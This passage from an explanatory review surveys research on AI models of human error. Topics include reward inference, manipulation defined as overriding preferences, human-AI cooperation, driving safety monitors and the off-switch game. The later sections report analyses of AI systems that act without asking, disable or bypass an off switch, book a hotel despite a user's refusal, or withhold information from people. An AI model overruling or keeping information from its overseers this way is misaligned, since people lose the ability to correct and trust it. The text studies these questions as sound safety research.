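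The test with real people had only seven participants. Fitting the precision helped when people steered through a slippery simulated world. It made little difference when they compared two routes, because they made few mistakes in that task.

For the ticket shopper, fitting the precision to full prices gives zero, as we saw earlier. With zero precision, an AI would no longer believe that she likes seller A, but it would also learn nothing from any of her purchases.

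A better model of human behaviour may not give a better estimate of what people want, depending on where its remaining errors fall. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the AI sees. They also prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if behaviour responds smoothly to goals, which roughly means that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Many simulated biases met this condition, and results from people playing a moon-landing game were also encouraging. But Hong and colleagues assume that the correct human model would single out one true reward function, and this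 assumption can be false.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can already predict what a person will do in every situation, and ask whether it could split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function. They prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

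Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, does not rule out such absurd planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three degenerate pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. The table shows these three pairs for the shopper, along with a sensible pair and its mirror image.

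| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What an AI serving this reward would try to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Compares the first prices shown | A cheap ticket is good | Show the fee at the start |
| Degenerate 1 | Ignores the reward and does what she does | Everything is worth 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Degenerate 2 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Let her carry on |
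| Degenerate 3 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | –1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing what she does |
| Mirror image | The sensible planner with the reward's sign reversed | An expensive ticket is good | Find her the highest price |

All five pairs predict the same purchases. The degenerate ones are simple because they add only a line or two to the full description of her behaviour that every pair must contain. The sensible pair needs more detail, such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full account of a person's planner would have to include differences like this.

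They argue that the sensible pair is complex but don't prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest program. The mirror image is harder to rule out because it needs only two extra minus signs. However simple the true explanation is, its exact opposite is about equally simple.

People nevertheless work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and conclude that an AI needs some too. The logit rule is one example. The calibration in Ghosal and colleagues' study relies on another, that people really pursue the goals they are given.

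Evidence about how someone thinks could also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer could tell which goal she had by seeing whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided they interpreted her thoughts correctly.

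### Overriding what someone wants

Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to define manipulation. Suppose a planner and a reward function together fit a person's behaviour. An AI's action overrides that reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. Hiding the ticket fee would be a mild case, and drugging someone into wanting something else would be an extreme one.

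The definition protects people only if the AI has chosen the right pair. With the sensible pair, hiding the fee costs the shopper $7 and counts as a small override. With the second degenerate pair, whatever she does is best for her by definition, so her regret is always zero and no page counts as overriding her wishes, however deceptive it is.

Uncertainty about the right pair can even give an AI a reason to change people. Suppose that leaving someone alone is worth 10 by her present goals. The AI could instead change her to want something very easy to provide, which would be worth 9 by her old goals and 200 by the new ones. If the AI gives the new goals a 1 percent chance of being what she really wants, changing her is worth 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200, or about 10.9, so the AI would do it.

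### Watching compared with intervening

Armstrong and Mindermann allow for any planner. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the problem can remain even when an AI knows roughly what kind of bias to look for. In the paper's simulation, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, sees whether it succeeds or fails, and gradually favours what seems to work. An AI sees the user's choices but not the results.

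Suppose a viewer enjoys 80 percent of thrillers and 40 percent of comedies, but forgets half of the films she enjoyed and counts them as failures. It will seem to her that she enjoys 40 percent of thrillers and 20 percent of comedies. She will behave exactly like an unbiased viewer who does enjoy 40 and 20 percent, if both start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish two such viewers. In their simulations, classifiers trying to tell them apart from up to 800 choices were right half the time, the same as guessing.

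This bias wouldn't stop an AI from recommending thrillers. If the viewer counts a success as a success with probability *u*, and a failure as a success with probability *v*, an option with true success rate μ seems to succeed at a rate of *v* + (*u* – *v*)μ. As long as *u* is larger than *v*, the best option still looks best to her. But the AI can't tell that she enjoys twice as many films as she thinks. If *v* is larger than *u*, she will drift toward the worst option, and the AI can't distinguish her from someone who has found the best one.

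A user with confirmation bias discounts failures more heavily the surer she already is that an option is good. She can become stuck with a poor option forever, and in one simulation such users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by round 1,000. But an AI can detect this bias by making her favourite option fail repeatedly, because an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one keeps choosing it.

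| Bias | Watching choices | Making an option fail on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Same distortion every time | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it if *v* = 0; otherwise unknown |
| Confirmation bias | Unknown | Reveals it, after 16 to 27 rounds in simulations |

The test doesn't work on the forgetful viewer because she recognises every failure as a failure, just as an unbiased viewer would. Biechy and colleagues suggest low-stakes tests with people who have agreed to take part. They don't recommend using the test on the public, noting that 16 failures in a row would drive most users away and that an AI should never fabricate results.

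### Showing and telling

An AI could also ask people what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared asking people with inferring their preferences from their choices, in a study of 267 people in the United States. Each person made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices in 13 new but similar problems.

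| Information given to the AI | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the written instructions. A simple economic model combining risk aversion with the logit rule, fitted to each person's 13 choices, did as well as Claude, at 75 percent. The written instructions seem to have worked less well than the choices mainly because of what people wrote, since instructions written by Claude worked about as well as the choices. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546.

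People also couldn't tell which approach suited them. Among those for whom one copy predicted better, 56 percent chose to rely on that copy, which isn't reliably different from guessing.

Stated preferences are no better a guide to what people like in AI answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 language models. People who prioritised a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, but not to answers whose text showed more measurable signs of it. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

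But Ellis and Huang measured how well an AI predicts later choices, and a later choice can repeat an earlier mistake. If the ticket shopper had taken part in a similar study, the copy that learned from her purchases would have scored well by predicting that she buys from seller A. The copy that read "find me the cheapest ticket" would have scored badly, even though it would have saved her $7.

### Predicting perfectly without knowing what helps

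Suppose an AI correctly predicts every purchase the shopper will ever make, including that she buys from A when the fee comes late and from B when it comes first. A model based on brand loyalty would fail to predict that switch. But the AI still can't tell from her purchases whether she wants a cheap ticket and misses late fees, or wants exactly what she chooses in each case and likes A better when its fee is hidden. Both explanations predict all of her purchases correctly, so observing more of them wouldn't help.

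Most people would dismiss the second explanation at once because they assume that where a fee appears doesn't change what a ticket is worth to someone. If the AI assumes this too, it can trust the purchases she makes when the fee comes first and treat the others as mistakes. The assumption is modest, but the AI can't learn it from her purchases.

In other cases, people don't agree on what to assume. Ellis and Huang included problems based on the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed $30 to an 80 percent chance of $40, for example, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, a person should choose the same prize both times. Past choices had the largest advantage over written instructions for people who often showed patterns of this kind, and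 no advantage for people who never did.

An AI could learn to predict both of these choices and still not know whether to repeat them on someone's behalf or point out the inconsistency. Asking the person might not settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers to the paradox were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

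## When does an accurate model of human error help people?

An AI can sometimes help people without working out everything they want. Two players in a cooperative game share a known score, and a pedestrian doesn't want a drone to hit her, whatever else she wants. In such cases, the AI mainly needs to predict what people will do next, including their mistakes.

### Cooking with a partner who errs

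A chess program can safely assume that its human opponent will play perfectly, because any mistake only helps the program. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) points out that the same assumption can hurt both players when they are cooperating. In one example, an AI chooses a plan that gives both players a score of 8 if the human replies with the best move. The human errs, and both score 1, the worst result in the game.

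They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they deliver. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and trained a network to copy the players' moves. They then trained an AI with this network as its partner. Two other AIs learned without human data, one by playing with itself and one by playing with a population of AIs.

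Sixty people each played with one of the three AIs. The AI trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In one kitchen, the AI that trained by playing with itself used only the top pot and waited for the person, who was filling the bottom one. In another, both AIs trained without human data would only go one way round a ring-shaped corridor and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

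The advantage was smaller than in tests with simulated partners, probably because real people learned to work around the AI's habits. An inaccurate human model could also be worse than a crude one. Carroll and colleagues tried a program that searches for the best plan given its partner's expected moves. It did well with an exact model of its simulated partner but got stuck in loops when its model came from a different half of the recordings.

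Practice with any unpredictable partner might have helped the AI as much as practice with a humanlike one. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because the AI trained with a population of partners also did badly with people. But *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an AI trained with partners that followed deliberately varied conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the average score of 25 people playing with this AI was higher than the average score with an expert human partner.

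Practising with varied partners helps an AI only if those partners differ in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes someone who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An AI that had practised with many partners, all of whom aimed for the highest score, ignored what she was doing and spoiled her tomato soups with onions. She had made no mistake by her own standards, so practice with clumsier partners wouldn't have prepared the AI for her.

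### Errors that repeat

The logit rule treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the AI already knows that she wants to get to work quickly, the logit rule still predicts that she will take B on the fifth day.

Laidlaw and Dragan apply the rule to whole policies instead. The probability that a person follows policy π is proportional to exp(β*J*(π)), where β is the precision and *J*(π) is the policy's average total reward. Good habits are therefore more likely than bad ones, but once a person has shown a bad habit, the AI predicts that it will continue.

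Suppose people follow their habits 90 percent of the time, and the AI initially gives a 27 percent chance that her habit is A and a 73 percent chance that it is B. After she takes A on the first four days, the AI is almost certain that A is her habit, and gives a 90 percent chance that she will take A on the fifth. A logit model that gave A a 27 percent chance on the first day would still give it 27 percent on the fifth.

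The ordinary logit rule predicted the next move no better than random guessing on recorded games between people in three *Overcooked* kitchens. The policy version did nearly as well as a network trained to copy people, even though it learned about each player only from a game of less than three minutes. It could do this because it was given the game's score as the players' goal.

The evidence that these better predictions help a partner is weaker, because Laidlaw and Dragan tested cooperation only with simulated people. An AI trained with partners drawn from their model did better in all three kitchens than one trained with logit partners. Letting it remember its partner's earlier moves made little difference. The benefit may therefore have come from training with a realistic range of habits rather than from adapting to one person, although an AI with memory is also harder to train.

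### Misjudging another driver's level

Accurately predicting how another driver will behave can help prevent a crash. Li and colleagues simulated a car that estimates how many steps ahead another driver reasons. Their level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles. A level-1 driver expects others to do this and so drives cautiously. A level-2 driver expects others to be cautious and so drives aggressively. At a junction without signals, the simulated car went first when it met a level-1 driver and gave way to a level-2 driver. If it had mistaken the level-2 driver for a level-1 driver, it would have pulled out in front of someone who expected it to stop.

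Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, measured the effect of such mistakes in a simulated motorway merge based on recorded California traffic. They trained each driver to respond to traffic one level below its own, then tested some of them in other traffic. They also trained another driver to choose its level at each moment based on the cars around it. The table shows the share of 1,050 runs that ended in a collision.

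| Driver | Traffic one level below | Traffic at its own level | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level-2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level-3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Chooses its level | – | – | 1.5% |

Every fixed-level driver crashed more often when its assumption about the traffic was wrong. The driver that chose its level did best in mixed traffic, but it was also the only one trained in mixed traffic. No humans took part, and the collision rates are far higher than on real roads, so comparing the columns is more informative than the rates themselves.

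Adapting one's level also doesn't guarantee safety. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) reports that in simulated merges before a junction, an adaptive level-k model crashed in 5.2 percent of runs, compared with 2.2 and 0.7 percent for two equilibrium models. The equilibrium models probably crashed less often because they were given the other driver's type, which a real car doesn't have, and so couldn't misjudge it.

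Engineers also test automated cars in simulated traffic made up of level-k drivers, as in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016). The test is realistic only if the traffic has the right mix of levels. The April 2026 survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* still describes estimating this mix from real traffic as a possibility.

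### Noticing that the model has failed

Since no model fits everyone, a robot would be safer if it could detect when its predictions are wrong. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a small drone that does this while flying around a person on foot. The drone assumes that she is walking straight to a known place, with some random deviation, and updates its estimate of the size of that deviation after every step.

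Suppose the drone considers only two values of the precision, 10 and 0.05 per metre, and thinks them equally likely. A step sideways adds half a metre to her walk. She would choose it over a direct step 0.7 percent of the time at the high precision and 49 percent of the time at the low one. If she steps sideways once, the drone's probability for the high value falls from 50 to about 1 percent. It takes seven direct steps to bring it back above 50 percent. Until then, the drone considers many more paths possible and leaves her more room.

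The drone doesn't need to infer why she stepped aside. She may have been sensibly avoiding spilled coffee that the drone can't detect. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat the precision as a measure of the drone's confidence in its model instead of the person's rationality. This avoids the problem of telling errors from preferences, which matters a lot when an AI uses the same formula to infer what someone wants.

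Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying through the same space. The table compares the drone that updated its confidence with one whose confidence was always high and one whose confidence was always low.

| Situation | Distance from the person | Time to reach its goal |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's model was right | About the same | About the same |
| The person avoided spilled coffee | Usually farther away | Sooner |
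| The person walked to an unknown goal | About the same | Several seconds sooner |

The people in the recordings couldn't react to the simulated drone, so this test doesn't cover situations where two parties adjust to each other. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to one such case, interactions between cars.

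Their system is a safety monitor that takes over from a car's planner when a collision threatens. A monitor that allows for every manoeuvre the other driver could physically make is safe, but intervenes constantly. Their monitor ignores manoeuvres that are very unlikely under a model of the other driver, and includes them again if the driver stops behaving as the model predicts. The table shows how many time steps per run each monitor was in control on a simulated roundabout.

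| Simulated driver | Monitor that allows for everything | Monitor that updates its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as the model predicts | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Behaves as predicted, with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, doesn't react | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision. A third version, which always treated its human model as correct, was in control for only 11.3 time steps with the distracted driver, and 25 percent of its runs ended in a crash. Using the human model spared the car many needless interruptions, and allowing for errors in that model prevented the crashes.

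Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between real drivers. Their monitor would have intervened less often than the one that allows for anything a driver might do, but it would still have taken over in some situations that people drove through safely. The monitor learns from what a driver has already done, so it has little evidence for predicting a sudden change by someone who drives normally until the last second.

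### Deciding what to point out

An assistant that helps people make decisions faces a different problem, since it has to know what counts as a better decision. In *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023) avoided this problem by running experiments in which they set the payoffs. They studied nudges, which change how options appear to make some choices more likely without removing any. They assumed that people look at a piece of information only if its expected benefit is worth the effort, and that a nudge works by changing this trade-off.

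Suppose a customer is choosing between two phone plans, and plan A looks $5 cheaper than plan B. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A has a hidden $20 fee. If she found the fee, she would switch to B and save $15, so checking is worth $1.50 to her on average. If she values the effort of reading the terms at $2, she sensibly doesn't check, and when the fee does exist, she pays $15 more than she would have for B. An assistant that moved the relevant line next to the price might reduce the effort to something she values at 50 cents, and she would then read it.

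An assistant can use the same calculation to choose which details to highlight when a person won't read them all. Callaway and colleagues first checked that their model predicted the effects of familiar nudges, such as default options and highlighted information. They then used it to construct nudges automatically, which improved people's decisions more than nudges based on simple intuitive rules. The result depends on knowing the payoffs, which an assistant outside the laboratory would have to infer or ask about.

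Some people need a reminder more than a better layout. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) had an AI estimate how quickly a simulated user forgets, using only the user's actions. The user has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and go to the place that has the same object. At every step, the user loses each stored memory of seeing the object with probability θ.

When θ is 0.4, the memory of a single sighting has a 22 percent chance of lasting three steps, while three sightings made at about the same time have a 52 percent chance that at least one is still remembered. It therefore makes sense for this user to linger over the object. In the simulations, a user with a θ of 0.4 lingered, and one with a θ of 0.7 went back to check again. A user who immediately forgot everything guessed without looking.

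These differences in behaviour let the AI estimate θ. Its average error fell by 90 percent within 45 steps, although at first it had trouble telling apart values such as 0.4 and 0.6. Zhu and colleagues then let an assistant stay silent, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or tell the user where to go for a larger one. The assistant learned the following pattern.

| User's chance of losing a memory at each step | What the assistant usually did |
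|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | Rarely intervened |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Gave many more reminders, and some directions |
| 0.9 or more | Gave directions at critical moments |

A reminder is useless to someone who will forget it at once, but an assistant that treated every wrong turn as random error would have no reason to expect the reminder to fail. However, every user in the tests was simulated, with the same kind of forgetting that the AI assumed, and the AI knew where the goal was. The tests show that the AI can infer a memory limit of a kind it already expects, but we still don't know whether this would help real people, whose memories fail in other ways too.

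### Patrols against imperfect attackers

A model of human error can also protect people other than the person it describes. Suppose one patrol boat can guard either a fuel terminal or a pier. A successful attack would do 100 units of harm to the public at the terminal and 10 at the pier, but would be worth 10 to the attacker at either place. An attack on a guarded target fails and gains the attacker nothing. The attacker learns how often the boat visits each place, but not where it will be on the day of the attack.

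If the attacker always chooses the best response, the boat needs to guard the terminal only slightly more often than the pier. With 51 percent of patrols at the terminal, an attack there is worth 4.9 to the attacker and an attack on the pier is worth 5.1, so he always picks the pier. A quantal response attacker hardly distinguishes between the two values and often picks the terminal. The table gives the public's average loss, with the attacker's precision λ set to 0.5.

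| Share of patrols at the terminal | Loss if the attacker never errs | Loss with a quantal response attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 5.1 | 26.0 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 8.6 |

The second schedule does slightly worse against a perfect attacker but much better against one who makes mistakes, because those mistakes can do great harm to the public even if they do little harm to him. Yang and colleagues (2011) compared the two approaches in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, using an online game in which people chose one of eight gates to attack while three guards defended them. Schedules based on quantal response generally protected the gates better than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

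In 2011, the US Coast Guard began scheduling boat patrols in Boston with PROTECT, a system that uses a quantal response model. *PROTECT: A Deployed Game Theoretic System to Protect the Ports of the United States* (Shieh et al., 2012) describes the results. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of attackers judged the port better defended than before. People who worked in the harbour reported seeing patrols everywhere, although the Coast Guard had added no boats.

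This is encouraging evidence from real use, but it can't show how much the model of human error contributed. The system also made patrols less predictable, which would help against almost any attacker, and there were no real attacks from which to estimate how attackers err.

### Cars that plan around your reaction

Other drivers, unlike attackers, have a claim to benefit from a model of their errors. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that a car that only predicts where others will go and keeps out of their way becomes defensive and hard for them to read. Their car accounts for how its own actions change what other drivers do. For each possible action *a*, it predicts the other driver's response *h*(*a*), then picks the *a* that maximises *R*(*a*, *h*(*a*)), where *R* is the car's reward function.

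Sadigh and colleagues predict the driver's response by approximating her as an optimal planner with her own reward function. Their examples include making another driver slow down, speed up or change lanes. In one, the car merges ahead of a driver because it predicts that she will brake. In another, it backs up slightly at a four-way stop so that the other driver will go first.

In the driving simulator study *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people drove significantly differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. A model of drivers based on encounters with cars that yield may therefore be wrong about how people treat a car that refuses to.

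*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of the same line of work in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), compares this influence to the way people nudge into a lane so that others slow down, and describes its aim as safer outcomes. But according to the volume, the car optimises its own reward, so whether the other driver benefits depends on whether that reward includes her interests.

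Suppose merging ahead saves the car's passenger four seconds and delays the driver behind by six. If the reward counts only the passenger's time and the risk of a crash, and the car's model predicts with high confidence that the driver behind will brake, the car merges. Braking isn't an error on her part, so this isn't exploitation as defined here, but she loses time for the passenger's benefit. If the reward counted her time equally, the same accurate prediction would make the car wait.

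## Does doubt about human judgement make an AI defer less or tell people less?

An AI that counts a person's interests as its own can still disagree with her about how to serve them. If it expects her to make mistakes, it may serve her better by acting without asking, or by leaving out details that would lead her to choose badly. Researchers study both possibilities with assistance games, in which a person and an AI share the person's goal but only the person knows that goal at first. The AI has no goals opposed to the person's, so any conflict in these games comes from differences in knowledge and judgement.

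### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action without knowing how good it would be for a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. Acting at once includes disabling the switch or bypassing her in any other way.

Let *U* be the value of the action to her, where 0 is the value of switching the robot off, and let π(*U*) be the chance that she lets an action of that value go ahead. If the robot waits, it achieves *U* when she approves and 0 when she doesn't, or E[π(*U*)*U*] on average. If it decides alone, it takes the better of acting, worth E[*U*], and switching off, worth 0. The value of deferring to her is the difference:

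Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

If the user approves every good action and stops every bad one, waiting keeps all the gains and removes all the losses, so Δ is never negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. By the assistant's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from –40 to 60 to the user. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she says yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

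Asking helps only because the assistant is unsure what she wants. If it knew the exact value of *U*, her answer would add nothing, and any chance of a wrong answer would make asking worse than deciding alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that an AI will keep deferring to a fallible person only if it is uncertain about her preferences. But uncertainty may not be enough to justify deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

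### How reliable does the person have to be?

Suppose an action is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and –2 otherwise, and the person judges it correctly with probability *q*. Acting alone yields 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. If the AI asks, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.7*q* and a bad one with probability 0.3(1 − *q*), so asking yields

2 × 0.7*q* − 2 × 0.3(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 0.6.

This is more than 0.8 only if *q* is above 0.7, which is also how sure the AI is that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, an AI defers only to someone who is right more often than its own best guess. It would ask a person who is right 85 percent of the time if it were 70 percent sure, but not if it were 90 percent sure. When the possible loss is larger, the person can be less reliable and still be worth asking. If a bad action cost 4 instead of 2, an AI that is 70 percent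 sure should ask anyone who is right more than 54 percent of the time.

For a person who follows the logit rule, π(*U*) is 1/(1 + exp(−λ*U*)), and a *q* of 0.7 corresponds to a precision λ of about 0.42. An AI that estimates her precision at 0.5 therefore asks, and one that estimates it at 0.3 doesn't. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use β for the amount of noise, so their β is 1/λ.) They also derive a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

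Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how much more likely she is to approve the action as it gets better, and *C* is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains because her decisions depend on what is good for her. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

According to the formula, making an AI less sure of itself than the evidence warrants should make it ask more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this works, but that the AI in their simulations produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty reduced that value more sharply when the AI had more actions to choose from.

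### One number is not enough

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the normal distribution and the logit rule. It shows that the AI's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the person's reliability in each of those two cases. The AI does better to act without asking when it would lose more from the person stopping good actions than it would save from her stopping bad ones.

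The table applies this to two people who are right about equally often.

| | Right overall | Result if a bad action costs 2 | Result if a bad action costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | – | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| AI asks someone who approves everything | 70% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| AI asks someone who stops every bad action and 40% of good ones | 72% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Asking the first person is pointless, but asking the second is very useful when bad actions would do serious harm. An AI that recorded only how often each person was right would treat them almost alike.

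Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that Wängberg and colleagues model a person who makes a mistake as someone trying to get the worst result. That is an odd explanation of why people make mistakes, but with only two options it gives the same numbers as treating the mistake as accidental.

The same paper also shows that low estimates of human rationality can come from how training data is collected. People who compare AI answers for training usually have to pick one, even if they can't say which is better, so they may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who does this will look irrational to the AI, even though she was inconsistent only because she wasn't allowed to decline to choose.

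### Listening without obeying

Very little doubt about a person is enough to make a confident AI stop deferring. In another version of the hotel example, Neth supposes that the booking is worth between –10 and 90, so the assistant is 90 percent sure that the user would like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking at once is better when ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. Her answer could be misleading because the assistant misheard her, or because she is deceiving it or herself.

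Letting the assistant hear her answer before it decides doesn't help. Suppose 2 percent of answers are misleading and she says no. There is still a 16 percent chance that she would like the hotel, and she would gain 45 on average if she did and lose only 5 if she didn't. Booking is therefore worth about 2.8, so the assistant would book despite her answer.

One reply is that the assistant is right to do this, given what it believes. Neth accepts that, but points out that the outcome then depends on whether the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify exactly what people want, but specifying reasonable initial beliefs about what people want may be just as hard.

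The hotel is an easy case because a wrong booking does little harm. If the assistant thought a mistake could be disastrous, the same calculation would favour asking. The danger is greatest when an AI is confident about an irreversible action and gives too little weight to how it could go wrong. Neth's example, also from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

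### When an order looks like a mistake

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a robot with a correct model can serve an imperfectly rational person better by working out what she wants from all her orders so far than by obeying each one. Her earlier orders can reveal that the latest was a mistake. In their simulations, less rational people eventually gained more from such a robot, although the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

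The effect of misjudging her rationality depends on how the robot learns. A robot that combines her orders with its initial beliefs gives the orders too little weight if it underestimates her rationality. A simpler robot ignores its initial beliefs and looks for the goals that best fit her orders. As we saw earlier, a wrong precision only rescales this robot's estimates, so it takes the same actions whatever precision it assumes.

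Leaving something she cares about out of the robot's model of her goals can be worse than getting her precision wrong. Suppose she dislikes noise, but the model doesn't include it. Her orders to use the quieter, slower machine will look like errors, and the robot may overrule them. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

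Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot test its model by obeying a number of orders, ten in their simulation, and checking whether it could have made sense of each one on its own. If it often couldn't, it should trust its model less, as the drone did when the person near it stepped sideways, and keep obeying.

### When neither side sees everything

An AI can also have good reason not to ask a person even when that person's judgement is perfect. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

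| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | –5 |
| **Version 2.0** | –1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which yields 1 on average. They can raise the average to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This works because legacy code does little harm on the wrong version, and the user can infer from a question that the code is modern.

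Garber and colleagues prove that the AI loses nothing by always deferring if the user has all the information it has, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the information she has. In between, giving the user more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best AI always asked a user who could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the whole number, it ran one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average result rose from 1 to 1.33. An AI may therefore rarely ask even if it doesn't doubt the user's judgement.

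These results assume that the user draws the right conclusion from the AI's questions. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who ignores what a question implies, and compare her to a level-1 player. Giving this user more information can make the result worse, because a fact that is a good guide on average may be a poor guide in the cases the AI refers to her. An AI that wants to help her may then prefer to tell her less.

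### The short manual and the full one

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this incentive directly. An AI interferes with a person's observations if it could have taken an action that told her strictly more but was otherwise the same. It might do this to communicate. For example, it might remove incompatible programs from a list because it has no other way to warn her about them. It no longer has that reason if it can tell her in terms she understands, without giving anything up. The AI can also have a reason to interfere because the person makes errors.

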